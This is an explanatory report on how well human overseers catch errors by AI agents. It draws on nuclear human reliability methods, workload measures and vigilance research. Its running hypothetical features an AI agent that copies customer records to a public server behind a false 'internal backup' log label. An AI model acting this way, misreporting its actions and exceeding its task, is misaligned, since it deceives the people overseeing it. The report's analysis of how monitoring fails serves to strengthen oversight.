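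Dependence matters whenever a developer proposes a second reviewer. If two engineers each miss 10% of bad commands and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, the second engineer misses 55% of the commands the first one missed, so 5.5% get past both. Two people who use the same screen and trust the same agent may be closer to 5.5% than to 1%.

SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, takes less work. According to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), it splits a task into diagnosis, with a base error probability of 0.01, and action, with a base error probability of 0.001. The analyst multiplies each probability by ratings for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the quality of the displays, fitness for duty and work processes.

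Take the agent that is copying customer records to a public server, and suppose the log wrongly labels the server as an internal backup. An analyst might treat the false label as making the problem highly complex, which has a multiplier of 5. If every other factor is normal, then

probability of failure = (0.01 × 5) + 0.001 = 0.051

Another analyst might count the label as a misleading display, for which the multiplier is 50:

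probability of failure = (0.01 × 50) + 0.001 = 0.501

A third might reason that the engineer is only following a written procedure, leave out diagnosis, and arrive at 0.001. All three analyses concern the same engineer, log and agent, but their answers differ by a factor of 500.

Two teams of professional analysts disagreed in this way. When both applied SPAR-H to a simulated accident with false instrument readings, the NRC's team rated the readings as complexity and a team from Idaho National Laboratory rated them as a display problem. The NRC team also left diagnosis out of most of its estimates, and it could cite the method's guidance for both choices.

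### Failed diagnosis and elapsed time

Other methods estimate failure from the time available. A time-reliability curve shows the probability that people still haven't made the correct diagnosis after a given time. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, built such curves from twelve crews working through severe accidents in the simulator for the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. They grouped similar actions together and assumed that the logarithms of the diagnosis times followed a normal distribution:

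probability of no diagnosis by time *t* = 1 − Φ((log₁₀ *t* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the manual operation of equipment that had failed to start automatically, the median time was 2.3 minutes, *μ* was 0.36 and *σ* was 0.46. The formula gives a 23% chance that a crew has not made the diagnosis after five minutes, 8% after ten and 2% after twenty.

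In the worked example, a crew has 70 minutes to open a valve by hand and needs 15 of them to reach and open it. That leaves 55 minutes for diagnosis, for which the curve gives a failure probability of 0.0014. But the curve is based on only 18 observations, and the 95% confidence limits run from 0.00004 to 0.047, a more than thousandfold range.

Response times varied greatly with the kind of problem. Crews took a median of about six seconds to back up an automatic shutdown by hand, but 10.5 minutes to override a false control signal when they had no direct indication that it was false. An overseer who has to realise that an agent's confident status report is wrong faces the harder kind of problem.

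Weston and colleagues had first hoped to choose curves by asking experts how difficult each situation was. After nine drills, operators and instructors rated how hard it was to recognise each problem and to decide what to do. Ratings for a single drill often covered nearly the whole scale, and the ratings for deciding were unrelated to the time crews took. A developer's guess about how hard its log will be to interpret deserves even less weight, because these raters had just taken part in the drills they were rating.

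The same arithmetic works for the engineer if somebody times her colleagues. With the slow halt control, she has 55 seconds to respond. If tests show a median response time of 40 seconds and a *σ* of 0.25, 29% of responses on this curve would still come too late. That figure assumes that everyone responds eventually. If one engineer in five never sees the log line, the total failure rate rises to 43%.

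### How the predictions compared with real crews

The NRC's international study tested these methods at the Halden reactor project in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews handled accidents in a full-scale control-room simulator, and thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research institutes predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The analysts did not know the results, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

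Each accident had a simple and a complex version. In one accident, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the simple version, but only 7 did in the complex version, where the radiation readings that normally indicate the burst also failed. One team had predicted a failure probability of 0.02. For another action, which required crews to recognise a leaking valve, a team predicted 0.025, and every crew failed.

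For a typical action in the burst-tube accidents, the estimates differed by a factor of about 100, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest. In the other accident, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, the factor was about ten. No method gave consistently cautious or optimistic estimates, so a developer can't assume that any of them errs on the safe side. Many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest actions, often because they assumed that a crew following a procedure had no more thinking to do. The real crews kept interpreting the plant's condition as they worked.

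The complex version of the water-supply accident shows how much can depend on that thinking. Crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry, and under the procedure they were to start it when two water levels fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges were faulty, so they would never show two levels that low. Of the ten crews whose runs the researchers could use, seven started cooling too late. Two started in time because of high pressure elsewhere, and only one started in time because it worked out that the gauges were wrong. An analyst who checked that the procedure was sound and the crew well trained would have missed this problem.

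The methods could also be too pessimistic. All seven late crews still started cooling before the reactor core was damaged, although one team had estimated a 31% chance that they would fail. Most teams assumed that the first failure would make a second more likely and gave too little weight to the new information crews received as the accident developed.

The experiment could expose overconfident predictions for hard tasks, but it could hardly check the low failure rates predicted for easy tasks. With no failures in 14 attempts, the 90% bounds on the true failure rate run from about 0.0001 to 0.13. Taken together, the predictions put the four hardest burst-tube actions in the right order. The NRC concluded that the methods have a reasonable basis but lack robustness.

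*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at a US plant in which more than one team could use the same method. The study compared nine teams' predictions with the performance of four crews. Teams using the same method mostly agreed to within a factor of about ten, and most ranked the actions correctly. Being able to visit the plant and interview its trainers may have helped them. But many underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, at which all four crews failed. Describing a task in more detail did not necessarily make the predicted probability more accurate, because the methods offered little guidance on turning the description into a number.

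An AI developer should therefore trust these methods more for ranking conditions by risk than for estimating absolute failure rates. If several analysts agree that false log labels are the most dangerous condition, the developer has good reason to test that condition first, but a predicted failure rate of 1% doesn't justify skipping the test.

### What has to be measured for AI oversight

Nuclear analysts can start from a handbook of error rates, though Bell and Swain warn that most of these rates are extrapolated from similar tasks in other industries and that there is little information on errors of interpretation or decision. The rates also assume normal plant conditions, no unusual stress and staff with at least six months in the job. Reviewing an AI agent's reasoning or code is almost entirely interpretation, and there are no settled task times or error rates for it. The agent may also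 change before any overseer has six months' experience with it.

The structure of these methods transfers better than their numbers. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, for example, divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and analyses how each could fail. A developer can use the same division to decide what to measure. The developer would time several reviewers on real commands and seeded errors, separating routine commands from difficult ones, and record how often the reviewers missed a problem and how long they took to notice the ones they caught. Those results would replace the borrowed times and error rates in the simulation.

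The developer should then check the model on a case it was not built from. For example, the developer could fit the model to data from reviewers overseeing two and four agents, use it to predict late answers and missed errors with six, and test the prediction in a small trial. If the prediction holds, the developer can use the simulation to explore shift patterns and queue rules that would be impractical to test one by one. If it fails, the model leaves something out. When an input is uncertain, the developer can run the model with the highest and lowest plausible values to see whether the difference matters. For example, if the role works only when reviewers catch 95% of errors, the developer needs to measure that rate precisely.

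A language model could also stand in for the overseer, reading the same prompts and log and deciding what to approve. This would be fast, and it might expose a confusing screen or an instruction that nobody could follow. But it has weaknesses as a prediction of human performance, because the model does not get tired and receives every line of the log unless somebody builds in limits on attention. It may also share blind spots with the agent it is checking, particularly if both come from the same developer.

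To validate a simulated overseer, the developer would need to give it and human overseers the same cases and compare which errors they miss, how often they reject sound commands, and whether they respond in the same way to a heavier workload or a longer shift. Matching the average human detection rate would not be enough. A language model and a group of engineers could each catch 80% of seeded errors but miss entirely different ones, and a screen designed around the model's mistakes would then do little to help the engineers.

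## Measuring mental workload

A simulation such as IMPRINT relies on somebody's estimate of how demanding each task is. Once a developer has real overseers, it can measure their mental workload by asking them how hard the work was, giving them a small second task and seeing how well they keep up with it, or recording bodily signals such as pupil size. Any of these may reveal strain before anyone makes a mistake, but the results often don't match one another or the number of errors people miss.

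### Asking people how hard the work was

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed in the 1980s to assess pilots' workload. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to simulated flight, in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. The final questionnaire has six scales, which the person rates from 0 to 100 in steps of five after a task. Five scales run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means more workload.

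The person then sees the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload of that task. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight. Suppose the engineer has just spent half an hour overseeing six agents:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 80 | 4 | 320 |
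| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | How successful she thinks she was | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform as she did | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 55 | 2 | 110 |

The products add up to 1,095, and dividing by 15 gives an overall score of 73. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. That gives a lower score here, 55, because her low physical demand counts as much as her time pressure.

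Researchers disagree about whether to weight the scales. NASA's manual says the two-part procedure reduces differences between raters. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a later analysis that attributes this improvement to averaging several scales, not to the weights. *Weight watchers* points out that anyone who compares the pairs consistently must give the top scale a third of the total weight and cannot rate two scales as equally important. But *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that leaving out the weights distorts what the index means and makes studies hard to compare. A developer can reasonably use the index with or without weights, as long as it doesn't switch between the two and conclude that a role has become easier.

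The performance scale is a problem for oversight because it depends on how well the person thinks they did. The engineer gave herself a good rating of 30 because she thought the session went well. She would have given the same rating if she had approved a destructive command without realising it. If someone told her about the mistake before she rated herself, she might choose 90, which would raise her weighted score from 73 to 77 for the same work.

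### Asking during the task

A questionnaire at the end also depends on memory and reduces half an hour to one number. Babaei and colleagues note that nobody knows how far such a rating reflects the worst moment, the average or the total amount of work. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army, describes several shorter scales, some of which people can answer while they work.

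The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a five-point workload scale for air traffic controllers. A light flashes every two minutes, and the controller presses a key from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). If the engineer rated her workload this way, the developer could see that it jumped in the fourteenth minute, when three agents sent prompts together. But each rating briefly interrupts her, and she may find it hardest to answer when she is busiest.

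Other scales measure effort or spare capacity. On the Rating Scale Mental Effort, people mark a 150-millimetre line that runs from no effort to extreme effort. On the Bedford scale, pilots follow a short decision tree to one of ten ratings of spare capacity, though "spare capacity" could mean free time, an unoccupied hand or attention to spare. On the Malvern Capacity Estimate, air traffic controllers estimate how much more or less traffic they could handle, which avoids some of this ambiguity. The engineer could similarly estimate how many more or fewer agents she could handle, and the developer could then check her estimate by adding an agent.

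### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

The detection response task comes from research on distracted driving and has an international standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016). Every three to five seconds, the participant receives a signal, which may be a light, a sound or a vibration, and presses a button attached to a finger (Stojmenova and Sodnik, *Detection-Response Task*, 2018). Researchers record how long each response takes and how many signals the participant misses.

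This method assumes that people respond to the signals with whatever attention the main task leaves over. Suppose the engineer responds in 300 milliseconds when she has nothing else to do, 400 while overseeing two agents and 550 while overseeing six. She may be judging the commands equally well in both oversight sessions, but her slower responses with six agents suggest that she has less attention to spare for anything unexpected.

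This interpretation holds only if she puts the main task first. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each task alone, then telling participants to maintain their performance on the main task even if they do worse on the other. The signal should also not require the senses or movements that the main task needs. For someone who reads commands all day, a vibration on the shoulder is better than a flashing light.

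*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used a vibration in this way with 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of Java code, 30 to 70 lines long, and took a four-question quiz on each. For half of the pieces, the student could consult Google's Gemini chatbot on a second monitor while reading, but not during the quiz. A response to the vibration counted as accidental if it came in under 100 milliseconds and as a miss if it took more than 2,500.

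Responses were 11.2% slower overall in the tasks with AI help. They were 12.7% slower during reading and 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Comprehension was almost identical, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without. The students' NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly either. White and colleagues argue that checking the chatbot's explanations against the code added a second job that the students did not notice.

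That may be right, but the questionnaire had a much smaller chance of detecting a difference, because it produced only about 120 scores while the comparison of response times used 8,048 button presses. Quiz scores were so close to the maximum that any benefit from the AI would have been hard to see. White and colleagues also acknowledge that a higher load can reflect deeper engagement. The students were explaining short pieces of code to themselves, which is a different task from deciding whether to stop an agent.

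The method has practical drawbacks too. Typing interferes with pressing the button, so the researchers excluded periods of typing. Including them would have made the apparent effect 13.5%. Responding to a signal every few seconds is also extra work, which could cause an overseer to miss something she would otherwise have caught. Vogl and colleagues suggest using a task that is already part of the job, such as radio calls for a pilot. For the engineer, this could be replying to routine messages from colleagues.

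### Pupils, heartbeats and brain activity

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously because the person doesn't have to answer questions or press a button. They usually take a baseline while the person rests or does something easy, then look for changes as the work gets harder.

**Pupil size.** An infrared camera films the eyes, and software measures the pupils, which widen slightly as mental demand rises. Pupils also respond to light, so if the engineer switches from a dark log to a white document, hers will narrow however hard she is thinking. Some newer measures use only small, rapid changes in pupil size to separate mental effort from the response to light.

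**Heart rate variability.** Electrodes on the chest record the intervals between heartbeats. Researchers commonly treat a drop in the variation between these intervals as a sign of high workload. Vogl and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this measure worked best in longer tasks. Fitness, stress, fear and fatigue also affect the heart, so the measure could wrongly indicate high workload in an overseer who is frightened but has little to do.

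**Brain activity.** Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Workload tends to increase slow theta waves and reduce faster alpha waves, but fatigue increases alpha waves, so an overseer who is both tired and overloaded may show little change in alpha. Another method uses light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance* (Bracken, Endsley and colleagues, 2020) describes blood flow there as rising with workload, then falling once a task becomes so hard that people disengage. A middling reading could therefore come from someone who is coping or from someone who has given up.

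Using AI also changes the nature of people's work, which makes their mental workload harder to measure. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports a lower ratio of theta to alpha activity on EEG when programmers used AI, which suggests less mental effort. The slower button presses in White and colleagues' study suggest more. Both results may be correct because the tasks were different, but a company with only the first result would have drawn the opposite conclusion from a company with only the second. The EEG study also warns against applying models of effort based on solo coding to AI-assisted work.

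### The search for a red line

Many designers would like a single limit, a level of workload beyond which performance breaks down. Human factors researchers call this the red line.

Vogl and colleagues explain the idea with a model of how performance changes as a task becomes more demanding. At first people keep their performance steady by trying harder. Eventually extra effort is not enough and performance falls, then collapses if demand keeps rising. The red line is the point where the fall begins. If the engineer catches 90% of bad commands with four agents and with five, but 70% with six, her red line lies between five and six. An employer might set a lower limit, at the point where she starts to strain, because months of hard effort can damage her health even if her performance stays steady.

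Nobody has managed to place a similar line at the lower end, where people have too little to do. In one version of the model, boredom shrinks a person's capacity, so even a small task takes up a large part of it and feels demanding. If that is correct, a high workload rating on a quiet night shift could mean that the overseer needs more to do.

Because the red line is defined by performance, a developer cannot find it with a questionnaire alone. Published NASA-TLX scores don't establish it either. Babaei and colleagues describe two large reviews of these scores. Grier collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.21 to 88.5. In two of the samples, people who only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found that scores were distributed symmetrically around an average of 42 and differed between fields, technologies, regions and settings.

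The engineer's employer can learn from these reviews that her 73 is well above average, but not whether it is too high, because the average covers many kinds of task that researchers happened to study, including tasks that people did badly. Some studies use fixed bands instead. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for managing prompts, treats 10 to 29 as medium workload, so its average of 21.06 counts as medium even though it is only half of Hertzum's average. Neither the band nor the comparison with Hertzum's average shows how many mistakes people made.

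The ratings are also hard to compare arithmetically. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale don't represent equal increases in workload. A score of 80 indicates a higher workload than a score of 60, but not necessarily a third higher.

### When the measures disagree

Different measures of mental workload do not always rise and fall together, as they would if workload were one thing. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes a study in which questionnaire scores and readings from five kinds of body sensor were largely independent of one another. In four simulation studies, including nuclear plant control and operating uncrewed vehicles, harder tasks always raised people's workload ratings, but the bodily changes differed between settings. Heart rate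 variability sometimes rose with demand instead of falling.

For an overseer, the relationship between workload and performance matters more. Matthews and colleagues compared overall NASA-TLX scores with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. They expected people who reported more workload to perform worse, but only four of the ten correlations showed this reliably. Even the strongest correlation, −0.35, means workload scores accounted for only about 12% of the differences in performance.

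Some of the weakest correlations between workload and performance come from tasks that resemble monitoring a log. Among 342 people who watched for signals for 12 minutes, the correlation between workload and detection was −0.01. Among 187 people who watched for 36 minutes, it was −0.12. In a driving simulator, the correlation between workload and speed of response to hazards was 0.02 among 173 people. People's ratings of their own performance were more informative than their workload ratings, correlating reliably with seven of the ten measures, but not with response to hazards.

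Workload ratings can differ from performance for several reasons. An overseer may report a heavy load but still catch every error because she is trying harder, or report a light load because she has lowered her standards and stopped reading the commands properly. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, concluded from three experiments that ratings depend mostly on how many tasks people are doing at once, and are less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks for the same mental resources. By that account, the engineer might rate three easy chores as harder work than reading two commands at once, even though she makes more mistakes with the commands.

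Psychologists call a task data-limited when more effort cannot improve performance. If the log doesn't show that a server is public, the engineer will miss the problem however much mental capacity she has left. Her workload score would be low, and the remedy would be a better log.

Comparing the same person across different conditions removes differences in how people use the scales. Matthews and colleagues note that workload measures may agree better in these comparisons, but not enough to restore the idea of a single underlying workload.

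### Critics and defenders of NASA-TLX

Criticism of NASA-TLX has sharpened recently. Babaei and colleagues reviewed its use at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found widespread problems in how researchers administered the scales and analysed the results. They then ran an experiment comparing it with a newer questionnaire, and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences designers care about. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* objects that researchers combine the six ratings without establishing what arithmetic the scales allow. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that the layout of the scales and the rounding of answers may bias the results.

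Defenders of the index point to its record. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) cites four decades of independent evaluations as evidence that the index is reliable and sensitive, and notes that nearly 10% of CHI papers in 2024 used it. Popularity is weak evidence, since researchers may choose a scale because others use it. Matthews and colleagues share many of the critics' doubts but offer a better defence. They argue that a measure can be useful without a settled theory if it predicts something that matters, and workload scales have helped to detect dangerous levels of demand and to compare interfaces.

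This defence is convincing, but it leaves the developer to show that a scale works for the role being tested. A scale that predicts pilots' errors may not predict those of someone who reviews an AI agent's code. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated agents to forecast people's scores before they attempt a task. Such a forecast could help developers choose between early designs, but even a perfect one would be limited by the weak link between people's ratings and the errors they miss.

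### Workload in people who supervise AI

More of the recent research covers people who use an AI assistant than people who supervise agents. When supervision studies measure workload, the scores are most useful for comparing designs. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants directed a swarm either by remote control or through an interface that handled more of the detailed movement. That interface reduced the average workload rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. Bodily signals have been less informative about missed errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that heart and breathing measures did not reliably separate the hidden defects programmers fixed from those they left in a coding agent's work.

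In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating workload from data about a person's working conditions instead of measuring the person. Their example is a submarine's fire control technician, who operates the combat system and, in their scenario, also reviews an AI system's security alerts for a network of nearly a thousand devices. The submarine already records much of what makes the technician busy. Under the proposed rules, load is high if a weapon is powered or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. Deep water and training exercises indicate low load.

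The system would use the workload estimate to decide which alerts reach the technician. When load is high, it would hold back low-value alerts and show only the riskiest step of an important one. It would estimate exposure to attack separately, because a submarine with open communication links can be in danger even when the technician has little to do. In that case the system would show more alerts. The proposal leaves out signals that an attacker could influence, such as how often the display changes.

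The proposal's advantage is that nobody has to wear a sensor or answer questions, but it includes no data from human operators. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that these records predict worse human review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and they say the thresholds still need calibration. The rules also don't account for differences between people, so a new technician and a veteran in the same situation would get the same estimate. If the system wrongly rates a serious alert as low in value, the technician may never see it, however attentive she is. The proposal therefore requires a record of every alert the AI handles alone and regular samples for human review.

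The engineer's employer could estimate workload in a similar way from data it already has, such as the number of waiting prompts, the number of active agents, and whether a software release or an outage is under way. To test the estimate, it would place seeded errors in quiet and busy periods and check whether the engineer misses more of them when the estimate is higher. It should also check whether the estimate adds anything to the AI system's confidence scores, which Conklin and colleagues treat as the standard to beat.

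### Using a workload score in a test

Suppose the developer runs three sessions with the same engineers, in varied order, and gets these averages:

| Agents | NASA-TLX score | Response to vibration | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 410 ms | 92% |
| 4 | 52 | 560 ms | 91% |
| 6 | 45 | 470 ms | 63% |

When the engineers go from overseeing two agents to four, their detection rate hardly changes, but their workload ratings rise and their responses slow by more than a third. They are probably keeping up by working harder, so the developer should retest them with four agents over a full shift, and with an unexpected problem added. Without the workload measures, the developer might have treated the two roles as equally safe.

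With six agents, both workload measures improve while the engineers miss more than a third of the errors. The engineers may have started to skim, which the developer can check from how long they spent on each command. If the acceptance criterion had been a workload score below 50, the developer would have rejected the role with four agents and approved the one with six.

The criterion must therefore be based on what overseers catch, what they wrongly reject and whether they act in time. Workload scores help explain the result. High temporal demand indicates too many prompts, while high frustration might indicate false alarms, so the developer should examine each of the six ratings as well as the total. It should also run some sessions without the vibrating signal, in case the signal lowers the detection rate.

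A workload limit can still be an additional condition. Matthews and colleagues note that excessive workload may contribute to chronic fatigue, which a one-afternoon trial would not reveal. If engineers pass the detection test but report near-maximum effort throughout, the developer has good reason to shorten the shift or reduce the number of agents before anyone does the job every day.

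## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare errors

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people detect signals during long watches and when signals are rare. Most of these experiments used simple signals such as tones, flashes and moving pointers. The experiments help explain why people miss errors, but researchers still disagree about how much long watches and rare signals reduce detection in real jobs.

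### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for blips from German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were extensively trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known experiment in 1948.

Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, a pattern known as the vigilance decrement.

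A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, participants waited for a telephone call. After an hour, they received a message urging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. Mackworth also warned some participants to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone. This warning had no effect, so the call may have helped more as an interruption than as encouragement.

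Other laboratories found the same pattern at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. In many experiments, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

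### Depletion or disengagement

Researchers mostly explain the decrement in one of two ways. According to the depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes this account as the predominant one. According to the disengagement account, the task is so monotonous that the person's attention drifts, although they have plenty left.

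The best support for depletion comes from experiments that vary how often harmless events occur. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people catch fewer signals, and their detection usually declines more steeply, when they inspect more events per minute, even if the share of signals stays constant. Detection also suffers when events come at irregular intervals, which keeps people from resting between them. In one experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection almost automatic and the decrement disappeared, as we would expect if effort causes it.

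Disengagement explains better than depletion why motivation matters. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that expecting money can reduce the decline in vigilance, and cites research linking lapses to thoughts unrelated to the task. If attention had simply run out, the prospect of money should not restore it, though depletion could still explain the result if paid participants push themselves harder with what remains. In the data from Matthews and colleagues, workload ratings hardly predicted missed signals, which also fits poorly with a simple depletion account.

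Depletion and disengagement may both affect the same overseer, but they call for different changes to her job. Depletion is a reason to give her rest or fewer log lines per minute, and disengagement is a reason to vary the work. A developer could give half of its engineers a ten-minute rest each hour and the other half ten minutes of a different task. If both groups recover equally well, the developer can rotate duties instead of scheduling rest.

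### Failing to see an error, or declining to report it

An overseer may start catching fewer errors because she has become worse at telling good outputs from bad, or because she notices the same warning signs but is less willing to act on them. Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent helped bring into vigilance research in the early 1960s, provides a way to measure these two changes separately.

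Suppose each command gives the engineer some impression of danger. Harmful commands tend to look more dangerous than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because a routine clean-up can look alarming and a destructive command can look routine. She refuses any command that looks more dangerous than a certain level, which is her response threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread,

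sensitivity (*d′*) = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

threshold = −*z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. This version of the threshold measures how dangerous a command must look, compared with the average harmless one, before she refuses it.

In her first hour, the engineer catches 90% of harmful commands and refuses 5% of harmless ones. By the third hour, she catches only 75%. At least three different changes could have caused this:

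| Situation | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands refused | Calculated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Third hour, with a stricter threshold | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 |
| Third hour, with lower sensitivity | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| Third hour, approving one command in six unread | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 |

If her threshold for refusing a command has become stricter, training her to recognise dangerous commands won't address the cause. She needs to know that the company prefers an unnecessary refusal to a deleted database, and that nobody will blame her for refusing unnecessarily. If her sensitivity has fallen, urging her to refuse more will mainly produce false alarms, and a clearer display or a slower log would help more. If she has stopped reading some commands, she may need breaks or other work.

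The detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Out of 500 harmless commands, she would refuse about 6 with the stricter threshold, 25 with lower sensitivity, and 21 if she skipped some commands. The last two are too close to separate reliably in a short trial, so the developer should also check how long she spent on each command.

Researchers have argued for six decades about whether the decrement comes from stricter thresholds or lower sensitivity. Early experiments by Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found stricter thresholds and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone within a burst of noise, and others listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, whose loudness they had to remember. Thresholds became stricter in every condition,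 but sensitivity fell only when people had to compare tones from memory at 30 sounds a minute.

A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that separate lapses of attention from losses of sensitivity and stricter thresholds. The first experiment found all three, but later ones consistently found only stricter thresholds and lapses.

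The engineer receives about one prompt a minute, so she is more likely to adopt a stricter threshold or skip reading than to lose sensitivity. Checking a fast log against rules she has to remember is closer to the conditions in which Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity. Displaying the rules beside each line would at least mean she didn't have to remember them.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, including those who look for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For example, a recruiter who oversees a CV-sorting tool is less sensitive to unequal treatment when she sees only one CV at a time. Even if she notices a pattern of low rankings for older applicants, she may hesitate to call it discrimination without stronger evidence, and training her to spot bias would do little to reduce that hesitation.

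The formula for sensitivity gives no finite answer when an overseer's false alarm rate is zero, as it would be if she refused none of 200 harmless commands. Researchers substitute a small number for the zero, but the result is only a rough estimate. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, rejected signal detection theory for vigilance data partly because false alarms are rare in these experiments. A developer should therefore report the raw detection and false alarm rates alongside any estimate of sensitivity.

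### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to search. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked untrained volunteers to search for tools in images of overlapping objects that resembled X-rays of suitcases. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of them did.

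Testing professionals is harder because a radiologist can't read thousands of scans in an afternoon. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment that avoided this problem. Radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in the laboratory. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same 100 cases to a hospital's normal work. They spread the cases over many months, so cancer stayed nearly as rare as in typical screening, where only three or four women in a thousand have it. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

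The hospital result matches the experiments with volunteers, although the two settings differed in more than prevalence, since a clinic also has interruptions and a queue of patients. Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who screen for cervical cancer and in newly trained airport screeners.

The effect does not appear in every study. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that early work with radiologists gave mixed results. Their meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly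 a sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

Feedback made the shift larger. When targets are rare, a person who learns after every case whether she was right is told repeatedly that there was nothing to find. In experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, rare targets made both experts and novices less willing to call a cell cancerous when they got this feedback, but not reliably when they didn't. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category as clear examples become scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees an unfair ranking might then start to reject rankings she would once have accepted.

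Few overseers learn the correct answer after every decision. The engineer gets partial feedback, because she hears about harmless commands she refused and usually sees nothing go wrong after an approval. This could make her stricter too, though the experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

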